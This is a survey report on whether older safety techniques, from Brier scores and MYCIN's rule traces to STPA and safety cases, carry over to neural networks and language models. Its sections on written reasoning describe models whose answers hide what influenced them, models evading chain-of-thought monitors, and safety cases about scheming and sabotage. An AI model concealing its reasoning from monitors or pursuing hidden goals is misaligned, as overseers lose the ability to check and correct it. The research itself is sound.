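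ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated random guesser. This is less strange than it sounds. A model that is right 80% of the time but always claims to be certain has an average penalty of 0.20. A program that picks one of four options at random and always states 25% has a penalty of 0.1875. Few people would choose the second, so a Brier score for confidence is useful only alongside accuracy.

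A system's confidence can also help people decide where to direct their effort. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open geometry conjectures that it judged it had at least an even chance of settling. They removed 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the rest. When a conjecture it settled was paired with one it did not, the model had given the settled one a higher chance about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. The percentages therefore carried some information about which problems to try first, which is a weaker property than calibration.

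Checking whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly is often more urgent. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This rate varies widely between leading models. It excludes correct answers, so two models with the same rate can have different overall error rates if one answers more questions correctly.

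Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in 2025 that common tests encourage this guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a penalty for wrong answers in advance. If each mistake loses three points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%, since the average gain at 75% is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

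The incentive is real, but it can't fully explain why models guess. The leading developers all compete on the usual tests, yet some of their models guess much more often than others. Developers evidently have a good deal of control over how often a model guesses, whatever those tests reward.

Proper scoring rules also survived the shift to language models unchanged. They still reward accurate confidence, but only when someone can determine whether an answer was right. Much of what these models write, such as a page of partly correct advice, cannot be scored this way.

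### Evidence-conflict measures

A well-calibrated system can still fail on a case that its builders never considered. If a network for monitoring pregnancy receives a man's blood sample by mistake, it will still return probabilities for the diseases of pregnant women, and those probabilities may look normal.

Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, devised a warning for such cases. Findings from an ordinary case should support one another, so they should occur together more often than if they were unrelated. For two findings x and y, the measure is

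conf(x, y) = log₂ [P(x) × P(y) / P(x and y)]

A positive value signals a possible conflict. In Charniak's example of the man coming home, the light is on with probability 0.13 and the dog is silent with probability 0.72. If these findings were unrelated, they would occur together on about 9.5% of evenings, but the network gives 6.6%. The conflict is log₂(9.5/6.6), or about 0.5, which is mild.

Jensen and colleagues return to Mr Holmes, who now has a seismometer that responds to both earthquakes and people walking about. The alarm rings, but the seismometer shows no vibration. The conflict is 4.5, so the combination is about 23 times rarer than if the two findings were unrelated. Laskey's *Conflict and Surprise* (1991) implies that, if the network is correct, a ratio of 23 or more can occur in at most one case in 23.

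The measure soon proved useful on MUNIN, a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. Jensen and colleagues asked its builder for a set of normal findings and were surprised to get a conflict of 23.3. They traced it to one part of the network, and the builder realised he had given them 200 microvolts for a measurement that should have been 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5.

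A rare but genuine case can also produce a high conflict value. If a flood could have set off Holmes's alarm, it would explain the findings, but the conflict is still 4.5 because floods are so unlikely. Jensen and colleagues therefore check whether the findings raise the probability of some rare cause enough to account for the conflict. A flood passes this check, and Holmes can look outside to see whether one has happened.

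Neural network researchers pursued the same aim and called it out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed flagging an image when the network's highest probability was low. This catches some unfamiliar images, but an overconfident network can assign a high probability to others.

Training a second network to estimate how probable each image is seems more promising, but in 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues found that such networks, when trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. A year later, Ren and colleagues at Google improved detection by comparing the probabilities from two networks, one of which captured mainly the background. Their method resembles older work on Bayesian networks. Jensen's formula compares the full network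 with one in which all findings are unrelated, and *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (1995) uses other simple comparison models, which it calls "straw" models.

The two methods are similar but seem to have been invented independently. Ren and colleagues were responding to the failures that Nalisnick's group had found, and their method doesn't build on conflict measures. It also doesn't trace a warning to a named finding, which is how MUNIN's builder could correct a single measurement. A low score for an image indicates only that something about it is unusual. Evidence-conflict measures therefore remained confined to Bayesian networks after the shift to learned networks. HUGIN, the software for which Jensen's group developed the measure, still offers it.

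Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for language models, because their training text covers almost every subject. Some developers flag prompts whose wording is very improbable. This catches attacks that rely on strings of gibberish, but an attacker who writes in ordinary prose can easily get past the filter. These filters have the same aim as conflict measures but use a different method, so the rating is again limited in scope.

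## Asking a system to explain itself

MYCIN's builders wanted doctors to accept its advice, so they let users interrupt a consultation and question the reasoning. A probability alone doesn't show a doctor how a system reached its conclusion.

### Reading back the rules

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes the two main commands, WHY and HOW. Suppose MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply, starting with the conditions it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient caught the infection outside hospital, the rule then gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor types WHY again, the program shows the rule that needs this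 result to help identify the exact organism.

HOW works in the other direction. If the doctor asks how the program reached its conclusion about the oxygen, it shows rule 27 and the certainty factor the rule contributed. If the doctor asks how it determined that the organism is gram-negative, it cites the doctor's answer to question 11.

MYCIN took these answers from a record called the history tree, which it built during the consultation. Each entry held a goal, such as finding the organism's category, and the question or rules the program had used to pursue it. If a rule had failed, the entry showed which condition caused the failure. The program moved up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW. The builders had built every rule from a library of 60 basic components, so the program could translate any rule into English with one template per component.

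These explanations were faithful, meaning they correctly reported what had produced the answer. The program printed the same rule it was executing, so its explanations could not go out of date the way explanations stored as separate text can (Swartout 1983, *XPLAIN*). By 1990 nearly all commercial tools for building expert systems offered explanations like MYCIN's.

### Following the trace to a missing rule

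An expert could also use the trace to correct MYCIN, with the help of a program called TEIRESIAS. In the example that Davis (1979) gives in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, MYCIN wrongly lists the bacterium Pseudomonas as a probable cause of an infection and misses two others. TEIRESIAS works backwards from the wrong entry:

1. It shows that rule 184 suggested Pseudomonas, partly because the organism's category was unknown.
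2. The expert replies that the category should have been Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS displays two rules that could have established this and marks the condition on which each failed.
4. The expert confirms that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied, so a rule must be missing.

The expert types the missing rule in English, then corrects TEIRESIAS's mistaken translation. TEIRESIAS reports that most rules about an organism's category also mention where it entered the body, and offers to add this condition. It then reruns the consultation with the stored answers. The new rule corrects all three errors by establishing the category, which stops rule 184 and allows another rule to find the two missing organisms.

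Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, which he chose because it would show many of the program's features. The example shows how the method works, but not how often an expert could find a real fault this way.

### The reasons behind the rules

The trace was much less useful for teaching. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes learning this when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight because the drug builds up in growing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth. MYCIN had no record of this reason, so it could report that it had followed the rule but couldn't justify it.

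Other gaps concerned the order of MYCIN's steps. One rule checked that a patient was at least 17 before testing for alcoholism, so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. MYCIN had no information about how age and alcoholism were related. It also often checked one possible cause before another only because someone had entered those rules first, and a faithful explanation of that order would be useless to a student.

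Clancey found that doctors often couldn't justify the rules either. They skip the steps between evidence and conclusion because these steps rarely vary between patients. But someone who doesn't know the reason for a rule can't tell when to break it. If tetracycline were the only drug that could save a child's life, most doctors would accept the damage to the teeth.

Swartout compared an expert system to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His program XPLAIN recorded the missing reasons by writing the expert system from medical facts and general principles of treatment, and keeping a record of how it combined them. He tested XPLAIN by using it to rebuild much of an existing program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly too large a dose.

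One of the principles was that a doctor should give less of a drug if something else about the patient adds to the drug's dangerous effect. XPLAIN searched its medical facts for such conditions and found two for digitalis, low potassium and high calcium, which both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, as digitalis does. If a doctor asked why the old program needed the calcium level, its only explanation was that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium. The rebuilt program could explain how high calcium affects the heart and why the program would reduce the dose.

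Clancey's group focused on diagnostic strategy. *NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) described a reorganised version of MYCIN that kept that strategy in separate rules with no medical content. One rule was that if two suspected diseases develop differently, the program should ask a question that distinguishes them. MYCIN's builders had repeated one principle about weighing evidence in 40 pairs of medical rules without stating it.

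*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) gives an example from NEOMYCIN. When a doctor asks the reason for a question about recent hospital stays, the program displays that it is completing the patient's general medical history and that some general questions remain. XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN both gave better explanations than MYCIN, and these were still based on the program's actual computation. But their builders had to write down much more knowledge than a program needed just to give good advice.

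### Explaining a network after the fact

A neural network also leaves a complete and faithful trace, because a program can print every multiplication that led from an X-ray to a diagnosis. But the numbers in this trace, like the network's weights, don't correspond to medical facts, so an expert who disagrees with the diagnosis can't do what Davis's expert did and add a missing rule. Developers usually have to train the network again on better examples and test whether the error is gone.

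Researchers instead tried to explain a network's answers after the fact by estimating which parts of the input mattered. For an image, the result is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the answer. The simplest method calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's score.

Even this calculation can mislead. The neuron from earlier, which computes max(0, 2x − 1), outputs zero when x is 0.4. A slight change in x leaves the output at zero, so the method assigns x no importance. But if x rose to 0.9, the output would be 0.8. More elaborate methods are designed to correct such errors, and many produce cleaner pictures.

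In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues, mostly at Google, tested whether these maps depended on what a network had learned. They took a network trained to recognise photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layers nearest the output. This destroyed the network's ability to recognise anything, so a faithful explanation should have changed too. The maps from the simplest method did change, but those from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same while only the layers nearest the output were random.

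The methods that failed the test behaved much like a program that traces edges. Someone who sees a bird's outline on a saliency map may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though the outline comes mainly from the photograph. Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is correct, because a map can change with the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

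This report therefore rates rule-trace explanation "confined" at the shift to learned networks. Engineers still use it where people write the rules, as in Amazon's policy language Cedar, which reports which policies decided each request. Saliency maps have the same aim as MYCIN's explanations, but they estimate which inputs mattered, whereas MYCIN reported the rules it had used.

### Written reasoning in language models

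Language models brought back explanations in ordinary sentences. Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can check this text for signs of a mistake or a harmful intention. Like MYCIN's trace, it is a series of readable steps that leads to a conclusion.

But a language model generates its reasoning the same way it generates its answer, one piece of text at a time. For each piece, the network processes everything written so far, so earlier steps can affect later ones, and it also performs billions of calculations that never appear in the text. MYCIN could draw a conclusion only by applying a rule, and it recorded every rule it applied in the history tree. When researchers at Anthropic cut short or altered models' reasoning in 2023, the final answer often changed on some tests but rarely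 on others.

Several experiments have measured how often a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

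*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning with the answer that the user sees. It covers 12 models whose weights anyone can download, 498 questions and six kinds of misleading hint. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives separate figures for the three models with the widest gaps:

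| Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint | Answer acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These percentages are less exact than they look. A model may choose the suggested wrong answer by its own mistake, and then it has no influence to disclose. The result also depends on how the text is judged. In *Lie to Me*, one language model rated 69.7% of cases faithful overall, while a keyword search combined with other models put the figure at 82.6%. The higher rates in 2026 are therefore not good evidence that models have become more open since 2025. But the gap between reasoning and answer in the table is far too large to be explained by the method of judging. Reading the reasoning is therefore a better way to learn what influenced these models than reading the answer, which rarely mentions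 it.

### The case for relying on it, and how long it may last

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should monitor written reasoning alongside other safety methods, even though it will miss some misbehaviour. Its main reason is that models need the text for hard problems, much as people need paper for long calculations. If a model can't complete a task without writing down the steps, a reader has a good chance of seeing how it did the task.

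The hint experiments don't test this argument well, because a model can adopt a professor's opinion without working anything out. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used hints that required a difficult calculation, and the models nearly always showed in their reasoning that they were using the hint. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, reports that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, even when researchers told them what to include or avoid.

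Both supports have since weakened. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model reached about six minutes. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content on request, but still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

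Many tasks that people give to agents would take a person much longer than 40 minutes, so models probably still need written reasoning for much of this work. But a long task consists of many short steps, and a model may be able to choose a harmful step without writing down any reasoning.

OpenAI's researchers expect the decline to continue. In September 2026, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* reported that safety researchers had noticed Astra reasoning less in visible text. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* linked better initial training and some changes in network design to stronger reasoning without text. It also found that later training can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder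 to monitor through their reasoning.

*Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report from May 2026 based partly on interviews with 25 experts, warned that the readable reasoning of current models was not guaranteed to last. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful. Developers can slow the decline, since it depends partly on how they design and train their models.

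The evidence supports using written reasoning as a source of warnings. If a model writes that it intends to delete a company's records, its developer should stop it and investigate. If the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, the developer has learned much less, because the model may have left out what mattered. MYCIN's trace was more reliable in this respect, because a rule missing from it had played no part in the conclusion.

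Rule-trace explanation is also rated "confined" at the shift to language models. The method was to read an explanation directly from the computation, and a model's written reasoning doesn't do that, though someone who counts any readable series of steps could argue for "adapted". Engineers can still keep exact records of the conventional software around a model, including every command an agent sends, but those records don't show why the agent sent them.

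## Analysing hazards and arguing that a system is safe

A log of an agent's commands helps engineers reconstruct an accident. Before they install a system, they also need to work out which accidents could happen, including those that start with a confused user or a missing procedure. They usually do this with hazard analysis. Someone must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For this decision, several industries require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

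### Failure modes of an insulin pump

In an automatic insulin pump, a sensor under the patient's skin measures blood sugar. Every few minutes a controller uses the reading to calculate a dose, and the pump delivers it through a thin tube. The patient enters each meal by hand so the controller can give extra insulin for it. Too little insulin makes the patient ill, and too much can kill within hours.

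Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military introduced in the 1940s, takes the parts one at a time. Engineers list how each part can fail and what would follow. They often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and the difficulty of noticing it in time, then multiply the scores. With invented scores, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of noticing | Product |
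|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads too high | Too much insulin | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Tube becomes blocked | No insulin | 7 | 5 | 3 | 105 |
| Battery runs flat | No insulin | 7 | 3 | 1 | 21 |

The engineers would start with the sensor, perhaps by adding a second one. But the scores are rough judgements, and multiplying them can mislead. A deadly failure that is very rare and very easy to detect scores only 10 × 1 × 1 = 10, while a minor nuisance with a 3 in every column scores 27.

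### Accidents without a broken part

The table has no row for an accident in which every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such accidents. It treats an accident as a failure of control, whether the controller is a program, a person or a whole team. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages, which would apply to the pump as follows:

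1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is the patient's death, and one hazard is that the patient has too much insulin in the body.
2. Draw the control structure. The patient instructs the controller, the controller instructs the pump, and the sensor reports the result.
3. Ask how each instruction could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe instruction could come about.

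In the third stage, the analyst asks the same four questions about every instruction. For "deliver a dose", they give:

| Question | Unsafe instruction |
|---|---|
| What if the controller doesn't give it? | No dose after a large meal |
| What if giving it is harmful? | A dose when blood sugar is already low |
| What if the timing or order is wrong? | A meal dose after the controller has already corrected for the meal |
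| What if it lasts too long or stops too soon? | Delivery continues overnight while blood sugar falls |

The third row leads to an accident that the first table would probably miss. Suppose lunch calls for 6 units of insulin, but the patient forgets to enter the meal. The controller detects the rising blood sugar and gives 4 units. The patient then remembers and enters the meal, and the controller gives the full 6. The patient has now received 10 units for a 6-unit meal, although no component has failed.

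The engineers can prevent this by making the controller subtract any insulin it has already given. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) points out that each requirement found this way is linked to a specific hazard and loss, so a later engineer can see why the requirement exists.

STPA takes a lot of work, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) considers this a bigger obstacle than doubts about its value. Mylius cites a more encouraging pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on a service's reliability. They found defects, and catching them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate was made in hindsight, when it was already clear which defects had mattered.

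### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case for the pump might begin with the claim that adults with diabetes can use it safely at home. An argument divides this into smaller claims, such as that the pump never gives insulin twice for the same meal. Evidence such as test results or patient trial records supports each smaller claim. The argument must also explain why the evidence is sufficient. For example, if everyone in the trial entered their meals on time, the trial doesn't show whether the pump is safe when patients enter meals late.

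Authors sometimes don't explain how their evidence supports their claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a template for advanced AI that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Without an argument connecting the two, a reader can't tell what the evidence would have to show.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The regulator sets goals instead of prescribing each valve and alarm, and the company must show how it has met them. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and its armed forces adopted safety cases in 2002.

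### The Nimrod inquiry

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the government's inquiry into the accident, recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod's safety case was only about a year old. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called it "lamentable". Haddon-Cave said in a later speech (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*) that the exercise had produced a large amount of paper declaring the aircraft safe but had missed obvious risks. The people involved had generally assumed that an aircraft with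 more than thirty years of service must be safe.

Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because an engineer who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In hazard analysis, the engineer instead looks for ways the system could be unsafe.

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the principles behind them, which include being succinct and written in-house. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea. They argue that a safety case should grow out of risk management, from the start of design until the system is retired. They compare this to aircraft engines, which are safe because of many careful design decisions,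 not because test aircraft have not crashed.

Another common answer is independent review. The Nimrod's safety case failed despite having an independent adviser, so review isn't enough unless the reviewer has the time, information and motivation to look for faults.

### From traceable code to traceable data

Safety cases and aviation rules for conventional software both depend on engineers being able to explain a design. DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, assumes that they can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that a network's weights don't allow this, because a person can't interpret them. (Structural coverage doesn't help either, since a single test can exercise every neuron.)

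The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance" instead. Engineers trace requirements to the training data, and the data to the finished network. If a network has to find runways in camera images by day, at night and in snow, its developers must show that their data cover all three conditions and are correctly labelled. They record which data and training run produced the installed version, freeze that version, and test it on images separate from the training data.

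If the network then misses a snowy runway, an investigator may be able to trace the failure to a shortage of snowy images. But nobody can identify the part of the network that finds runways in snow, or show that the network does only what its developers asked for. The record shows how the network was developed, which is weaker evidence than an explanation of how it works.

*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that engineers can check some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and cannot check others at all. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks a planned international standard, ED-324, puts too much emphasis on how developers build a network and too little on measuring the finished product.

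Regulators have responded to these weaknesses by limiting what networks may do. EASA will initially refuse learned components at levels A and B, the two most critical. An early American project involved a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Its developers chose this function because it is at level D, near the bottom of the scale, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network met the rules.

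Hazard analysis has changed much less. EASA states that AI does not change the principles of safety assessment, though engineers need extra guidance to apply them. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the new standard the two bodies are writing still requires a functional hazard assessment, which determines how serious each possible failure would be. If the result is more serious than level C, developers can't use the standard.

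ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers cars with AI components. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. The rules require a vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that they are built around a safety case. An official told the forum that the rules rely more on this case and on monitoring vehicles in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

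Most of the aviation documents are still drafts or proposals. Their dates below come mainly from EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of regulators, and *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for the group drafting ED-324.

| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Learned components in aviation | Issue 2 published in March 2024; proposed issue 3 published in June 2026 |
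| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed in November 2025 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Developing aviation systems with learned components | Draft; target date moved from June to 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| UN rules on automated driving | Fully driverless vehicles | Adopted on 24 June 2026 |

### Safety cases for language models

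Developers of the most advanced language models have borrowed safety cases, although no outside regulator requires them in this form. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and has published sketches and templates. Google DeepMind's rules require an internal body to approve a safety case before the company releases a model widely, according to ConductAtlas's summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

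In a published safety case, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company argues that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation to do this. As evidence, it cites tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro performed too poorly to have both.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the argument's clarity and the decision to publish the tests, but found that it did not define "severe harm" or specify whether "the model" included the tools connected to it. The published material included no hazard analysis. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release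 or had written it only as research.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost over $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved deception. The second example is weaker, since the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about a model acting on its own goals. The incidents still show that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks, and a model with harmful goals could exploit that.

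An argument that a model is safe because it lacks some ability also stops holding once the model gains that ability. When the argument depends on a model lacking awareness of its situation, developers are already working to increase that awareness because, as Barrett and colleagues note, it makes a model more useful.

Anthropic has used a broader mix of evidence. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered Claude Opus 4's capabilities, its behaviour in tests and the safeguards around it. They concluded that the risk of its actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. They judged that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Because they did not think these general points were enough, they also examined specific routes to harm. In *Lessons Learned from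 the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says that the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, and that the resulting 60-page report covered nine such routes.

Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" because they were estimating the risk, not arguing that it met a level fixed in advance. This may reduce confirmation bias, since they have no required answer to reach, although they still work for the company that sells the model.

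Two reviews, one internal and one by METR, accepted the pilot report's estimate of the risk but questioned parts of its reasoning. In a later report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. Outside reviewers can therefore find problems that a developer's own staff have missed or accepted, but such reviews are not guaranteed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that the trust that oversees Anthropic had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so.

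The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and would rather developers focus on gathering evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers such evidence throughout development. They agree with much of the criticism as it applies to AI companies, which usually write their arguments after training a model, when it is too late to choose a safer design or different training data.

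### Hazard analysis of AI systems

Mylius reports that the leading AI companies mention workshops and discussions with experts but do not describe any systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius used STPA to analyse one scenario and found causes of harm that unstructured methods might miss, though one scenario is not enough to show how often those methods would miss such causes.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to both the development and operation of AI systems, and found possible sources of harm in each. It also turned the method into a guideline that allows for opaque systems with uncertain abilities. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* used language models for part of the analysis to reduce the effort involved. Because its tool could overlook a hazard, the study also ran STPA on the tool, treating the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call as controllers.

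### Usefulness, generality and regulation

Hazard analyses and safety cases survive changes in technology partly because they can be applied to almost any system. STPA can treat a language model as a controller as easily as it can a pilot, and a safety case can contain any kind of evidence. Regulators in several industries also require both, so companies would keep producing them even if they did little good. Serious accidents are too rare for a simple comparison of companies that do and don't use these methods to show whether they work.

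Hazard analysis is more likely than the safety case to have lasted because it works. It produces a list of specific dangers that engineers can check. If STPA suggests that a pump might give insulin twice for one meal, they can enter a late meal and see what happens. A safety case produces confidence that a system is safe, which is much harder to check, and in the Nimrod's case that confidence was wrong. Safety cases probably survived more because of their generality and regulation, though a good one also shows outsiders exactly which step of the argument to challenge, as DeepMind's did.

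Hazard analysis survived both shifts intact. It never guaranteed a complete list of hazards, and STPA already covered people, whose possible actions nobody can fully list either. For language models, this rating is based more on how the method works than on how often developers use it. Someone who gives more weight to the extra guidance for AI could argue for "adapted".

Safety cases survived both shifts in adapted form. For learned networks, engineers kept the structure of claims, arguments and evidence, but had to replace the link from requirements to code with weaker evidence about data and training. For language models, developers rely mainly on tests of what a model can't or doesn't do, often run after training. They usually decide for themselves whether the safety argument is good enough.

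## Counting what survived

Hazard analysis and safety cases complete the list, so all seventeen techniques now have a rating for each shift.

| Technique | Learned networks | Language models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-competency requirements | Intact | Adapted | A program can check output in a fixed format, but not free text |
| Structural test coverage | Confined | Confined | A neuron doesn't correspond to a requirement |
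| Blind comparison with experts | Intact | Intact | Judges need only the answers |
| Rule-base anomaly checking | Confined | Adapted | Networks have no rules, but developers give language models written instructions |
| Model checking | Confined | Adapted | Networks have too many possible inputs, but an agent's plan can be small |
| Plan validation | Intact | Intact | The validator needs only the plan and a description of the task |
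| Automated program proof | Adapted | Confined | Solvers can handle small networks, but nobody can formally specify honesty |
| Lyapunov stability proofs | Adapted | Confined | Solvers can check small learned controllers, but a conversation has no equation of motion |
| Reachability and barrier certificates | Adapted | Adapted | Looser bounds for networks; a short list of facts replaces the equations for agents |
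| Gain and phase margins | Confined | Confined | The calculation needs a linear loop |
| Backup controllers | Intact | Adapted | The main controller can be anything, but language models rarely have a backup that anyone can verify |
| Sensitivity analysis | Confined | Confined | An expert can't correct a single weight |
| Proper scoring rules | Intact | Intact | The score needs only forecasts and outcomes |
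| Evidence-conflict measures | Confined | Confined | The formula needs probabilities for named findings |
| Rule-trace explanation | Confined | Confined | A network's computation doesn't consist of readable reasons |
| Hazard analysis | Intact | Intact | Engineers can treat any system as a controller |
| Safety cases | Adapted | Adapted | The structure stayed, but the evidence became weaker |

### The shares and their uncertainty

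| Rating | Learned networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 of 17 (35%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Adapted | 4 of 17 (24%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| Confined | 7 of 17 (41%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Lost | 0 | 0 |

These percentages describe seventeen techniques. To use them as a base rate for other techniques, we need to allow for chance. The usual textbook formula for a margin of error works badly on small samples. For the "lost" row, it gives a margin of zero, as if seventeen cases could prove that no technique is ever lost. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better formula in 1927. If a share p of n cases survived, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

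(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. Ten survivors out of 17 give p = 0.588, so the interval is

(0.588 + 0.113 ± 1.96 × √(0.0142 + 0.0033)) / 1.226 = (0.701 ± 0.260) / 1.226

or 36% to 78%. For the "lost" row, the formula gives 0% to 18%.

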